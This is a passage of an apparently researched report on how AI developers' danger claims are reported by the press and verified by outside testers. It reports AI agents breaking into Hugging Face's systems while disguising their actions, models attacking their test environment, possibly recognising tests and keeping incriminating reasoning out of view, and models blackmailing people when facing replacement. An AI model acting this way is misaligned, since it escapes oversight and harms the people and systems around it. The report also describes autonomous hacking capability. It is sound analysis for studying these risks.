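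OpenAI's reassurances are harder to check. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) states, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It also describes a new test, modelled on the break-in, that gave models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and the newer Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or better at recognising that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, which would make the second explanation harder to rule out.

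News reports placed the blame differently. The summary of *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton, 2026, Defense One) described hundreds of agents "disguising their actions and even sacrificing themselves". Logs can show that one agent stopped and others carried on, but "sacrificing" attributes a motive to the agent that stopped. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News said agents hacked external websites "after being allowed to escape", which puts the responsibility on the companies. Both descriptions concern real events, but the first would probably make readers worry about the models' intentions, and the second about the companies' supervision.

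### A "Critical" rating and a hardened network

Three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, OpenAI warned about a different model, the forthcoming Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level of hacking ability in its safety framework that none of its models had reached before. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

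A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. Because Astra might have seen the software flaws used in that benchmark during training, OpenAI built a similar test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results are impressive, but one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and outsiders could not examine the flaws while OpenAI was still reporting them to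 the software's owners.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are a poor guide to what models find hard. This outside test shows a large improvement, but it also shows that Astra had limits on real systems, which the first condition is about.

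AISI, the British institute that had tested Mythos, came closer to testing the second condition. Its network, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research. Most of its earlier practice networks contained a weak route for the model to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes this one as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". AISI gave the models a goal but no instructions on how to reach it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the earlier GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

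Luck is an unlikely explanation for 12 successes in 12 runs, because a model with a true success rate of 74% would achieve that only about one time in 40. But all 12 runs took place on the same network, so they show that the model can reliably defeat Zero Energy but are much weaker evidence of how it would do against another company's defences.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test's other limits:

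- AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- One important Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks.
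- A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The configuration error matters most because it let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access to them. This weakens the claim that the models defeated a hardened network from the outside. The error doesn't explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since all three attacked the same network. AISI also noted that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' results, so some limits of the test may have made the models look less capable than they are.

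The rating has solid support from AISI, which doesn't sell the model, although its test included no defenders who might have caught it. AISI's results appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public. They also don't address OpenAI's other claim, that its safeguards made the release safe enough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, before any other protection was applied.

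The headlines were accurate but selective. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline comes from a single run, and the article also gives the median, 15.4 hours. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) left the models' safeguards out of the headline, as almost any headline would. *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026), published in September, presented what was then only OpenAI's judgement as an established fact. The judgement later proved well founded, but readers in September could not have known that.

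### The cases side by side

| Case | Claim | Evidence released | Who could check | What they found | How the press reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | It writes convincing text that people may misuse | Larger and larger versions, then the full model | Anyone, by November 2019 | The text was convincing; OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse in nine months | As a model "too dangerous to release" |
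| Blackmail test, 2025 | Models facing replacement resort to blackmail in a staged scenario | The scenario, the rates and the code | Anyone with access to the models | The behaviour is real in the scenario; its frequency elsewhere is unknown | AFP led with the threat and mentioned the stress-testing much later |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Chinese state hackers had AI do most of the work | A report without victims' names or technical indicators | The victims and the authorities | Nothing public that outsiders can compare with Anthropic's account | Some headlines marked it as a claim |
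| Hugging Face, 2026 | An AI system broke in; OpenAI then said it was its own | Separate accounts from the victim and the developer | Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR | The break-in happened; its causes rest largely on OpenAI's account | As an escape by scheming agents, or as poor supervision |
| Astra's "Critical" rating, 2026 | It can attack well-protected systems without human help | Test scores and general descriptions of exploits | Irregular and AISI | Strong support, on a network without active defenders | As a fact in September, before AISI's test |

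Counting the rows would not reliably show how often companies raise false alarms. These cases are well known because they were dramatic or disputed, and several are here because somebody managed to check them. Claims that people have forgotten or couldn't check may have been right more or less often.

The count would also depend on how each claim is defined. The GPT-2 warning was true if the claim was that the model wrote convincing text, and false if the claim was that fake news would soon follow. The espionage report can't be counted as either true or false until someone confirms or refutes it. Two of the five cases concern OpenAI's hacking models in the same summer, so they are hardly independent.

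Even if five warnings were picked at random and three proved true, the share of true warnings overall could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. A useful estimate would need a list of every danger claim that a fixed group of companies made over several years, and a rule for deciding which had come true, written before anyone looked at the outcomes.

That list would still omit dangers that nobody announced. OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the public learned of them only afterwards. To find out how often companies fail to warn, researchers would have to start with incidents and work back to what each company knew at the time.

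## How newsrooms report these claims and what their standards ask

Few of the headlines about these five cases were false. More often they left out a condition, as AFP did with the invented office, or presented a company's judgement as fact, as one headline did with Astra's "Critical" rating. These examples can't show how common such headlines are, because anyone looking for bad headlines will find some. Researchers have measured AI coverage more systematically, but most studied how newspapers write about AI in general, not how they handle warnings from the companies that sell it.

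### What studies of AI coverage have measured

The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in news about AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found a more mixed picture in 208 articles that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Only a few articles used the language of hype, such as comparisons with electricity or fire, and they usually confined it to a sentence or two linked to people developing the product. Disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises was more common.

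The tone depended heavily on whom the reporter quoted. Of the 52 articles whose only sources had a stake in the product, 71% mainly stressed its benefits, compared with 46% of articles that quoted sources with and without a stake, and 12% of the 41 that quoted nobody with a stake. University researchers could also count as having a stake if they were developing the system themselves.

Part of this difference probably comes from the choice of subject. A reporter might call the developers for a story about a new tool for reading X-rays and a lawyer for one about a wrongful arrest, and both stories may be fair. Reporters can also supply the criticism themselves. Among New York Times articles that quoted only interested parties, 38% still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

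Applying these figures to danger claims would be a mistake, because Vicsek and colleagues counted any risk as a negative. If a reporter repeated a company's warning that its model could shut down a power grid, without checking it or calling anyone else, the story would count as negative about AI. The study also ends before ChatGPT appeared. Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the word "superintelligence" hardly appeared.

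Later coverage contains more alarm. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study by João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen, who examined the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They too found less hype than critics of the press assume. In all three newspapers, they found the idea that AI's impact is unavoidable but its course uncertain, which they call "open-ended technological inevitability". All three also commonly compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate change.

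Magalhães argues that journalists who present AI as inevitable serve the interests of Big Tech. On this view, a gloomy article can help a company as much as a cheerful one, because both assume the technology is coming. This argument resembles the one about criti-hype and has the same limit. Finding the theme in an article does not show whether the reporters repeated a company's claim or looked at the investment and drew their own conclusion.

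Two more recent studies cover the period after ChatGPT. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, looked at impacts, quoted sources and ethical concerns in New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles about generative AI. The newspapers wrote most often about effects on society and the economy, and attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. This is again a study of AI coverage in general. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, an analysis of American coverage, is closer to the subject because it looked at fear. The fears centred on disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and existential risk. So the news in 2024 still covered present harms alongside the risk of extinction, although a list of themes doesn't show how much space each one got.

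None of these studies measures how often newspapers pass on a company's danger claim without checking it. To find out, researchers would have to collect the warnings, the documents behind them and the news stories that followed, and record what changed at each step. Researchers in Cardiff have done this for health news.

### From press release to news story

Exaggeration in a health story can come from at least two places, the reporter and the press office that announced the research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) matched 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles they were based on and any news stories that followed, 668 in all. They compared the strength of the claims in each. If a journal article reported only that people who drink wine get a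 certain disease more often, and a news story said that wine causes the disease, they counted the story as exaggerated and checked what the press release had said.

Between 33% and 40% of the press releases went further than the journal article, depending on the type of claim. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

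| Type of exaggeration | 2011, exaggerated release | 2011, accurate release | 2014–15, exaggerated release | 2014–15, accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a cause from a correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Applying animal or cell research to people | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |
| Giving stronger advice than the article did | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |

The results for causes and for animal research held up well, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect their definition was at fault. Under it, a press officer who reports a benefit of chocolate and sensibly adds that readers shouldn't eat too much would count as exaggerating.

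These rates suggest that roughly seven in ten of the exaggerated news stories about correlations in 2011 repeated an exaggeration from the press release, and that reporters or their editors introduced the rest. That year, 92 stories about correlations followed an exaggerated press release and 169 followed an accurate one. At rates of 81% and 18%, about 75 of the first group and 30 of the second would be exaggerated.

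This doesn't prove that press releases cause the exaggeration, because press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate some of the same findings. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial. Nine press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. For a random selection, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" in place of "increases", or an explicit statement of what the study could not show.

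Press offices were free to refuse, and many of the releases in the comparison group were already cautious, so the two groups ended up fairly similar. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when the researchers had tried to adjust the release and in 52% when they had not. The gap was much larger, 60% against 32%, when they compared stories by the releases' final wording. This second comparison was not randomized, but it reflects what reporters read. Only about 20% of stories included a caveat when the press release had one, and none did when it didn't.

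Cautious press releases were covered as often as the others, 55% in both groups. Sumner and colleagues had also found no clear advantage for exaggerated releases. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the matter isn't settled. Still, a press officer who cuts a caveat to win coverage may make the release less accurate and gain little coverage.

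A company's blog post plays much the same role in AI news as a press release does in health news, and the system card corresponds to the journal article. The blog post from Larkfield, the invented developer, already said "more than half" and omitted the baseline before any reporter saw it. The comparison is imperfect, because a system card is the company's own account and doesn't get the peer review that a journal article does. Reporters may also trust a company less than a university, and a famous AI company will get coverage whatever it writes. The health figures are therefore a good reason to compare blog posts with system cards, but they can't be used to estimate how often AI news exaggerates.

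### Pressures on reporters

Journalists mention speed more than any other pressure. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, Marisa Porto of the University of North Carolina says newsrooms can't keep up with the stream of new models and that "the system rewards what's new". The system card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages. At two minutes a page, a reporter would need a full working day to read it, and other outlets would have published by then.

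Porto says newsrooms neglect follow-up reporting on whether a product worked and whether people adopted it. Felix Simon, who has studied AI coverage at Oxford, has noticed a tendency to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic says reporters rush together to cover whatever fills their social media feeds. When they do this with a danger claim, it also makes a single announcement look like many independent reports.

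Few reporters have the background to challenge a technical claim quickly. Cade Metz told The Objective, in *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, that when ChatGPT appeared he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the New York Times. He said AI then became part of everyone's beat, much as the internet did in the 1990s. A political reporter may now have to write about a hacking test because a senator mentioned it, without knowing what a baseline is.

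An embargo gives reporters time to check a claim, but it also lets them all publish at the same moment. Suppose Larkfield briefs five reporters who may publish at nine o'clock on Tuesday. If one of them takes another day to reach a security expert, the other four will still publish on Tuesday, and few people will read the later story. Each reporter therefore has a reason not to wait, even though all five might prefer to take the extra day.

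Exclusive access creates a different pressure, because the company decides who gets it. A reporter who hopes for the first interview about next year's model has a reason not to annoy the company this year, even if nobody there makes a threat. This effect is very hard to measure, since nobody records the questions reporters chose not to ask. Reporters depend on the company even more when a model is restricted. Even curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, never got to use Mythos, so most reporters had little hope of testing it.

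Many publishers also have business ties to the companies they cover. The Objective notes that many newsrooms have partnerships to share content with OpenAI, that the Associated Press has announced a licensing agreement with the company, and that the Online News Association runs a programme on AI in journalism with Microsoft. The New York Times, by contrast, is suing OpenAI over copyright, and the Pew Research Center's *Society of Professional Journalists updates Code of Ethics* reports that the Trump administration has sided with OpenAI.

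Readers have good reason to want to know about both kinds of tie, but there is little evidence that either changes what reporters write. Vicsek and colleagues' sample ended in June 2022, months before ChatGPT started the rush. In its own report on the warnings of September 2026, the AP pointed out how OpenAI and Anthropic might profit from them, which a news agency protecting a customer would be unlikely to do, but that is only one article. A better test would compare a newsroom's coverage before and after it signed a deal, then compare that change with the change at newsrooms without one.

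### What journalists' codes ask

Most newsroom rules about AI cover how journalists use it, but not how they should report an AI company's warnings about its own models. According to The Objective, policies generally require journalists to be open about using AI and to have a person verify what it produces. Wired won't publish text that AI has written or edited. When reporting company warnings, journalists have to rely on general codes of ethics.

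The best-known American code belongs to the Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), which adopted a revised version in October 2026. The society's announcement, dated 5 October and published in Editor and Publisher as *SPJ overwhelmingly approves revisions to its Code of Ethics*, states that members approved the revision with 93% in favour. *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (SPJ Colorado, 2026) gives the same figure and adds that the board had endorsed the changes on 25 September. The Pew Research Center was early when it told readers in September that the society "has updated" its code. *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (Noveck, 2026) had reported on 1 September that the text was a draft and that members would vote on it in October.

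The Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014) still applied when Anthropic announced Mythos in April and when the newspapers wrote about Coxon and Astra in September. It says journalists should "verify information before releasing it" and use original sources whenever possible. For a danger claim, this means reading the system card as well as the blog post. Journalists should also take special care not to oversimplify when "promoting, previewing or summarizing a story", which covers headlines and social media posts. The code also says the public should have as much information as possible "to judge the reliability and motivations of sources". A story about a company's warning should therefore mention what the company sells and, in the autumn of 2026, that it was about to sell shares.

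The code also says journalists should be "cautious when making promises" but keep the ones they make. A reporter who accepts an embargo should honour it, and so should ask before accepting whether it leaves room for outside comment. Journalists should also "gather, update and correct information throughout the life of a news story". This may be the code's most demanding line for danger claims, because the evidence often arrives long after the first story. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, for example, came out almost three months after the model.

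The revision responds to AI mainly as a tool journalists use. The draft the society released in August never mentions AI by name, because the committee did not want the text to become dated. Columbia Journalism Review's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026) quotes the draft's new line that "speed, technology or medium do not excuse inaccuracy or unfairness". The 2014 code already said that neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy, so a reporter rushing out a story about a dangerous model is no less obliged to be accurate than before. According to SPJ Colorado, the revised code also covers verification, source transparency and fairness in reporting allegations.

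The code is voluntary and unenforceable. Eric Deggans, a critic at National Public Radio who served on the committee, told Noveck that he wished news outlet owners would read it, because they too often press their employees to do unethical things. Better instructions for reporters will not remove the pressures of speed and money if those pressures come from their employers.

In Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen give more specific advice. They tell reporters to distrust the industry's claim that only its own people understand AI. The linguist Emily Bender suggests calling experts in whatever the tool is supposed to do. When a company said its product would revolutionise mental health care, the right people to ask were experts in therapy. By the same reasoning,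 the best people to call about Mythos were the programmers who maintain the software it checked. Stenberg's account of how five reported flaws were reduced to one shows how much they can add.

The guide also tells reporters to ask how a company measured its result and whether the test resembled real conditions. It advises them to find out which mistakes the model makes rather than repeat a figure like "95 percent accuracy", since a false alarm and a missed case can do very different kinds of harm. This advice applies equally to danger claims. A reporter who had asked Larkfield whether the test machines had their usual defences would have learned the most important fact missing from its post.

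The guide's advice that journalists should not believe a company's claims without real-world validation needs adjusting for warnings about danger. It was written about products that might not work, such as a tool for predicting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before researchers found that it performed much worse than advertised. Waiting for proof protects readers from false claims about a product, but waiting to report a warning can leave them exposed if the danger is real. A reporter can still report that the company made the claim without vouching for it, as long as the story says that nobody else has checked it.

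Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, says in the same Columbia Journalism Review guide that inaccurate headlines often influence lawmakers, and that people like her then have to try to undo the damage. Senator Chris Murphy's response to the 2025 espionage report shows how quickly a warning can become an argument for a law. Some headlines had presented that story as a claim, but careful wording does not guarantee that readers will treat it as one.

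### Sincere founders and marketing

Journalists who cover AI disagree about how much good faith to show the people they interview. Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about Silicon Valley's culture and contributes to The Atlantic, thinks reporters should assume that founders and engineers mean what they say. In The Objective, she cites Dario Amodei's forecast that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. She says he may be wrong but "isn't making it up as a marketing claim". Ed Zitron, who hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and also works in public relations, replies that the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you" and that the best reporting "pierces through the marketing veil".

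Sun and Zitron disagree less than they seem to, because Sun is talking about what a founder believes and Zitron about what a company gains. Both can be right about the same statement, but neither the founder's belief nor the company's gain shows whether the statement is true. Sun makes this point about Amodei. Zitron says he goes into every story prepared to be wrong and becomes more sceptical the more he wants something to be true.

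They differ more on how to report. Sun wants more reporters to live in San Francisco, use the products and get to know the people who make them. She has met technology journalists who had never tried ChatGPT, and thinks this makes their descriptions out of date. Zitron quotes a line from the film *Almost Famous*, in which an older critic warns a young music writer that he can't make friends with the rock stars. Metz, who lives in San Francisco, recommends travelling to places like Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology very differently.

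Sun's method works better for claims about how employees feel than for claims about what a model can do. Axios reporters spent months talking to dozens of employees and learned that the employees were frightened, which system cards would not have shown. But knowing an engineer well is little help in deciding whether a model can break into a hardened network, and a reporter who has come to like the engineer may find it harder to ask for the failed runs. Zitron's suspicion is more useful for claims about what a model can do, provided the reporter asks for evidence instead of just assuming that every warning is marketing.

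Editors also shouldn't decide how prominently to run a claim based on whether they think it is sincere. Amodei's sincerity doesn't show that his forecast about jobs is right, so a newspaper that puts it on the front page needs to include economists' views, employment figures and a note of how his earlier forecasts turned out.

### Rewriting a headline about Mythos

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos is a good exercise for reporters because its most quoted claim appears in two wordings. Anthropic first wrote that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including "some" in every major operating system and browser. The second sentence could be read to mean that it had found thousands in each.

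The headlines below are invented, but each contains a mistake that an editor could make in good faith.

| Invented headline | How it changes the meaning |
|---|---|
| AI finds thousands of flaws in every major operating system | It turns a total into a count for each system, and omits that the number comes from the seller |
| New AI can break into any computer | It turns flaws into break-ins, although some flaws are hard to exploit, as Anthropic admitted about the one in FFmpeg |
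| Experts confirm thousands of flaws found by Anthropic's AI | It turns a check of 198 reports by Anthropic's contractors into a check of them all |
| Anthropic promised thousands of flaws, but researchers found one | It treats the one public database entry that mentioned Glasswing as the number of flaws, when 40 entries credited Anthropic's researchers and others were still secret |

The first headline follows Anthropic's second sentence almost word for word. A reporter who copied that sentence would have quoted the company accurately but misled readers, much as health reporters do when they repeat an exaggerated press release. A reporter without technical training could catch the problem by reading the whole announcement, noticing that the two sentences differ, and asking Anthropic how many flaws it found in each system.

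The trial by Adams and colleagues suggests how to match wording to evidence. They reserved "increases" for experiments and used "may increase" for weaker evidence. A reporter can likewise write "found" when outsiders have confirmed a flaw and "says it found" when the only evidence is the company's own count. "Found" was fair for the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, because anyone could read its details on the day of the announcement, but not for the thousands of flaws that only the company had counted.

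A ten-word headline could then have read "Anthropic says its AI found thousands of serious software flaws". The story might have begun like this:

> Anthropic says its new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, has found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, including at least one in every major operating system and web browser. The company has published details of a few, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It is keeping most of the others secret while the software's developers fix them, so outsiders cannot yet check the total. Contractors for Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic sells access to its models and plans to charge for this one after a free trial for selected organisations.

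This is about as long as the opening of an ordinary news story. It tells readers who made the claim, what evidence the company published, who had checked it and what the company sells. It doesn't call the claim hype, because on that day nobody outside Anthropic knew whether it was. It also leaves out the boast that the model surpasses "all but the most skilled humans", which Anthropic had not supported with a direct comparison. A longer article could quote that line and note the lack of a direct comparison.

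Many people will see only the headline, and the word "says" may have little effect on how they read it. Bratton and colleagues mention earlier research in which readers did not consistently distinguish between phrases such as "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". If the same is true of "says it found" and "found", an editor would do better to use a few words for a plain fact, such as in "Anthropic says AI found thousands of flaws; most remain secret". That headline is also ten words long, but it omits "serious" and "software" to make room for why readers can't yet be sure.

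Newsrooms should update their wording when the evidence changes. By 22 May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had confirmed 1,094 high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software. A newspaper that had covered the announcement could then have run the headline "Reviewers confirm 1,094 serious flaws found by Anthropic's AI" and explained in the article that the reviewers had also downgraded nearly a third of the real flaws they checked. Keeping "Anthropic says" for those 1,094 flaws would by then have understated the evidence, though it would still have been right for the thousands that nobody else had examined.

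## What independent verification requires

When a newspaper changes "Anthropic says" to "reviewers confirm", it trusts the reviewers to have done the job properly. Outside reviewers can still make a doubtful claim look like an established fact if they test a different version of the model or let the company choose which findings to publish. Each requirement below prevents a particular error.

### Setting up the test

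A claim has to be precise enough for a test to show that it is false. Larkfield, the invented developer, wrote that its model "meaningfully advances offensive cyber capability". Almost any improvement would count as an advance, so hardly any result could refute this. A testable version would be: "Given a description of a known flaw and two hours, the model writes a working exploit for at least 40% of common programs with their usual defences running." Larkfield's outside evaluator tried the model on 15 programs with defences running, and it broke into two of them. A model with a true success rate of 40% would break into two or fewer less than 3% of the time, so the claim would probably be false. Larkfield would also have to write down the 40% threshold before anyone saw a result, so that it couldn't lower the threshold afterwards.

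Testers also need the model version and settings the company used, including the instructions, tools, time allowed and state of the safeguards. Suppose a sceptic asks Larkfield's public chatbot for an exploit, gets a refusal, and announces that the model can't write exploits. Larkfield tested the model without safeguards, so the refusal doesn't contradict its result. Models also change after a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer apply.

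A full count includes failures, false alarms and tests the company ran but did not mention. In a hypothetical case, Larkfield runs 20 hacking tests on a model that is no better than its predecessor. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an apparent improvement by luck, the chance that at least one will is 64%, and Larkfield could publish only that one. To prevent this, a company can list its tests before running them and report every result. Schneier and David Lie wanted disclosure of aggregate performance figures to be compulsory. Baselines show what people could already do without the model, so that the model is not credited with it.

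The number of programs tested matters because small samples are noisy. On the strict count, Larkfield's model succeeded on 18 of 40 programs and the junior tester on 12, a gap of 15 percentage points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 36 points in the model's favour to 6 points in the tester's. If the same rates held over 160 programs, the range would shrink to between about 5 and 25 points in the model's favour. Rerunning the model on the original 40 would help less, because it would show how well the model does on those programs but little about how it does on other software.

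Checking a claim that a model never does something takes many test runs. A model that behaves well in 100 runs out of 100 could still misbehave about 3% of the time. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs with no failures, and even that may not be enough for a model that handles millions of tasks a day.

### Choosing the testers

Testers' pay and access should not depend on the result. An evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and a developer with several evaluators to choose from can hire the most lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an auditor.

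Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is harder to keep an evaluator's access from depending on its findings than to do the same for its pay, because a charity can fund the evaluator, but only the developer can let anyone test an unreleased model unless a law gives someone else that power.

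Evaluators also need the right to publish. If a company commissions ten reviews and blocks all but the six favourable ones, readers will see only reviews that agree. A company might also block a review for being too reassuring, for instance if it was raising money and the evaluator had found that the model it called dangerous was quite ordinary. The company can reasonably ask the evaluator to correct factual errors and remove secrets, but the evaluator should be free to tell readers that it removed material and whether its conclusion depended on that material.

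A second team should repeat the work, since even honest, well-funded teams make mistakes. If the second team only reruns the first team's files, it can catch errors in counting but will copy any error in the design. The UK's AI Security Institute accidentally gave the Astra models a better starting position on its Zero Energy network. Anyone who reran the models on an exact copy of that network would have repeated the mistake, while a team that built its own would probably have avoided it.

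### What each kind of claim needs

These requirements best fit claims about what a model can do. Claims about incidents and future models need different evidence, because nobody can rerun an incident or test a model that doesn't exist yet. The claims in the table are invented.

| Kind of claim | A version precise enough to fail | What an outsider needs | Substitute or method for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
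| Capability | "This version writes exploits for at least 40% of these programs in two hours, with defences on" | The version, settings, all attempts, baselines and access to the model | A second team runs its own test |
| Behaviour under test | "In this scenario, the model deletes the log in at least 20% of runs" | The full scenario, the number of runs, the model's written reasoning and versions of the scenario with one detail changed | A second team reruns the scenario, then writes a new one |
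| Incident | "On 3 May the model entered another company's server without permission" | Original logs, the model's instructions, the safeguards in force and the victim's account | Someone compares records that the developer and the victim kept separately |
| Forecast | "There is a 70% chance that a model will take over this test network by 31 December 2027" | A date, a probability, a rule for deciding the outcome and the forecaster's earlier forecasts | Someone scores many forecasts from the same person or company |

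A single forecast proves little, whether or not it comes true. If Larkfield published 50 forecasts, each with a 70% probability, about 35 should come true. If only 20 did, readers would know to discount the next one.

### Standards for reporting tests

Most readers never test a model, so they depend on what the developer reports. In August 2025 researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A developer following it should explain how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, and how they tried to get the model's best performance. The report should also give the results with their uncertainty, compare them with human or other baselines, and explain how they affected the developer's conclusion.

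STREAM doesn't cover hacking, but Larkfield's system card would do badly by a similar standard. The card omitted the junior tester's baseline score and described the outside evaluator's work in one sentence. A reader using the standard as a checklist could spot the missing baseline without knowing anything about exploits.

A completed checklist doesn't show that the developer's report is true. The company could still have chosen an easy test or misread its own logs. Someone has to see the underlying material to check the report.

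### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims much as accountants check their finances. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, the theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would assess the whole company as well as its products, because a model that employees use can cause harm before any customer sees it.

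The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper describes this as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine its risks more broadly. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

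At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper says neither level is feasible yet. METR had already written, in a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, that its own methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

The access an auditor needs grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. Some information may be too sensitive to take off site, so a few members of the audit team could read it at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material the company can't share directly, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

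Auditors can fail too, so the paper recommends creating a body to oversee them. This body would be patterned on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test or assess AI systems. Wider auditing could bring those organisations more work, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully. But the levels make it harder for an evaluator to oversell a quick test, because a client can ask which level the test reached.

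### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows the value and the limits of deep access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR researchers were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and did roughly the work of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

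METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

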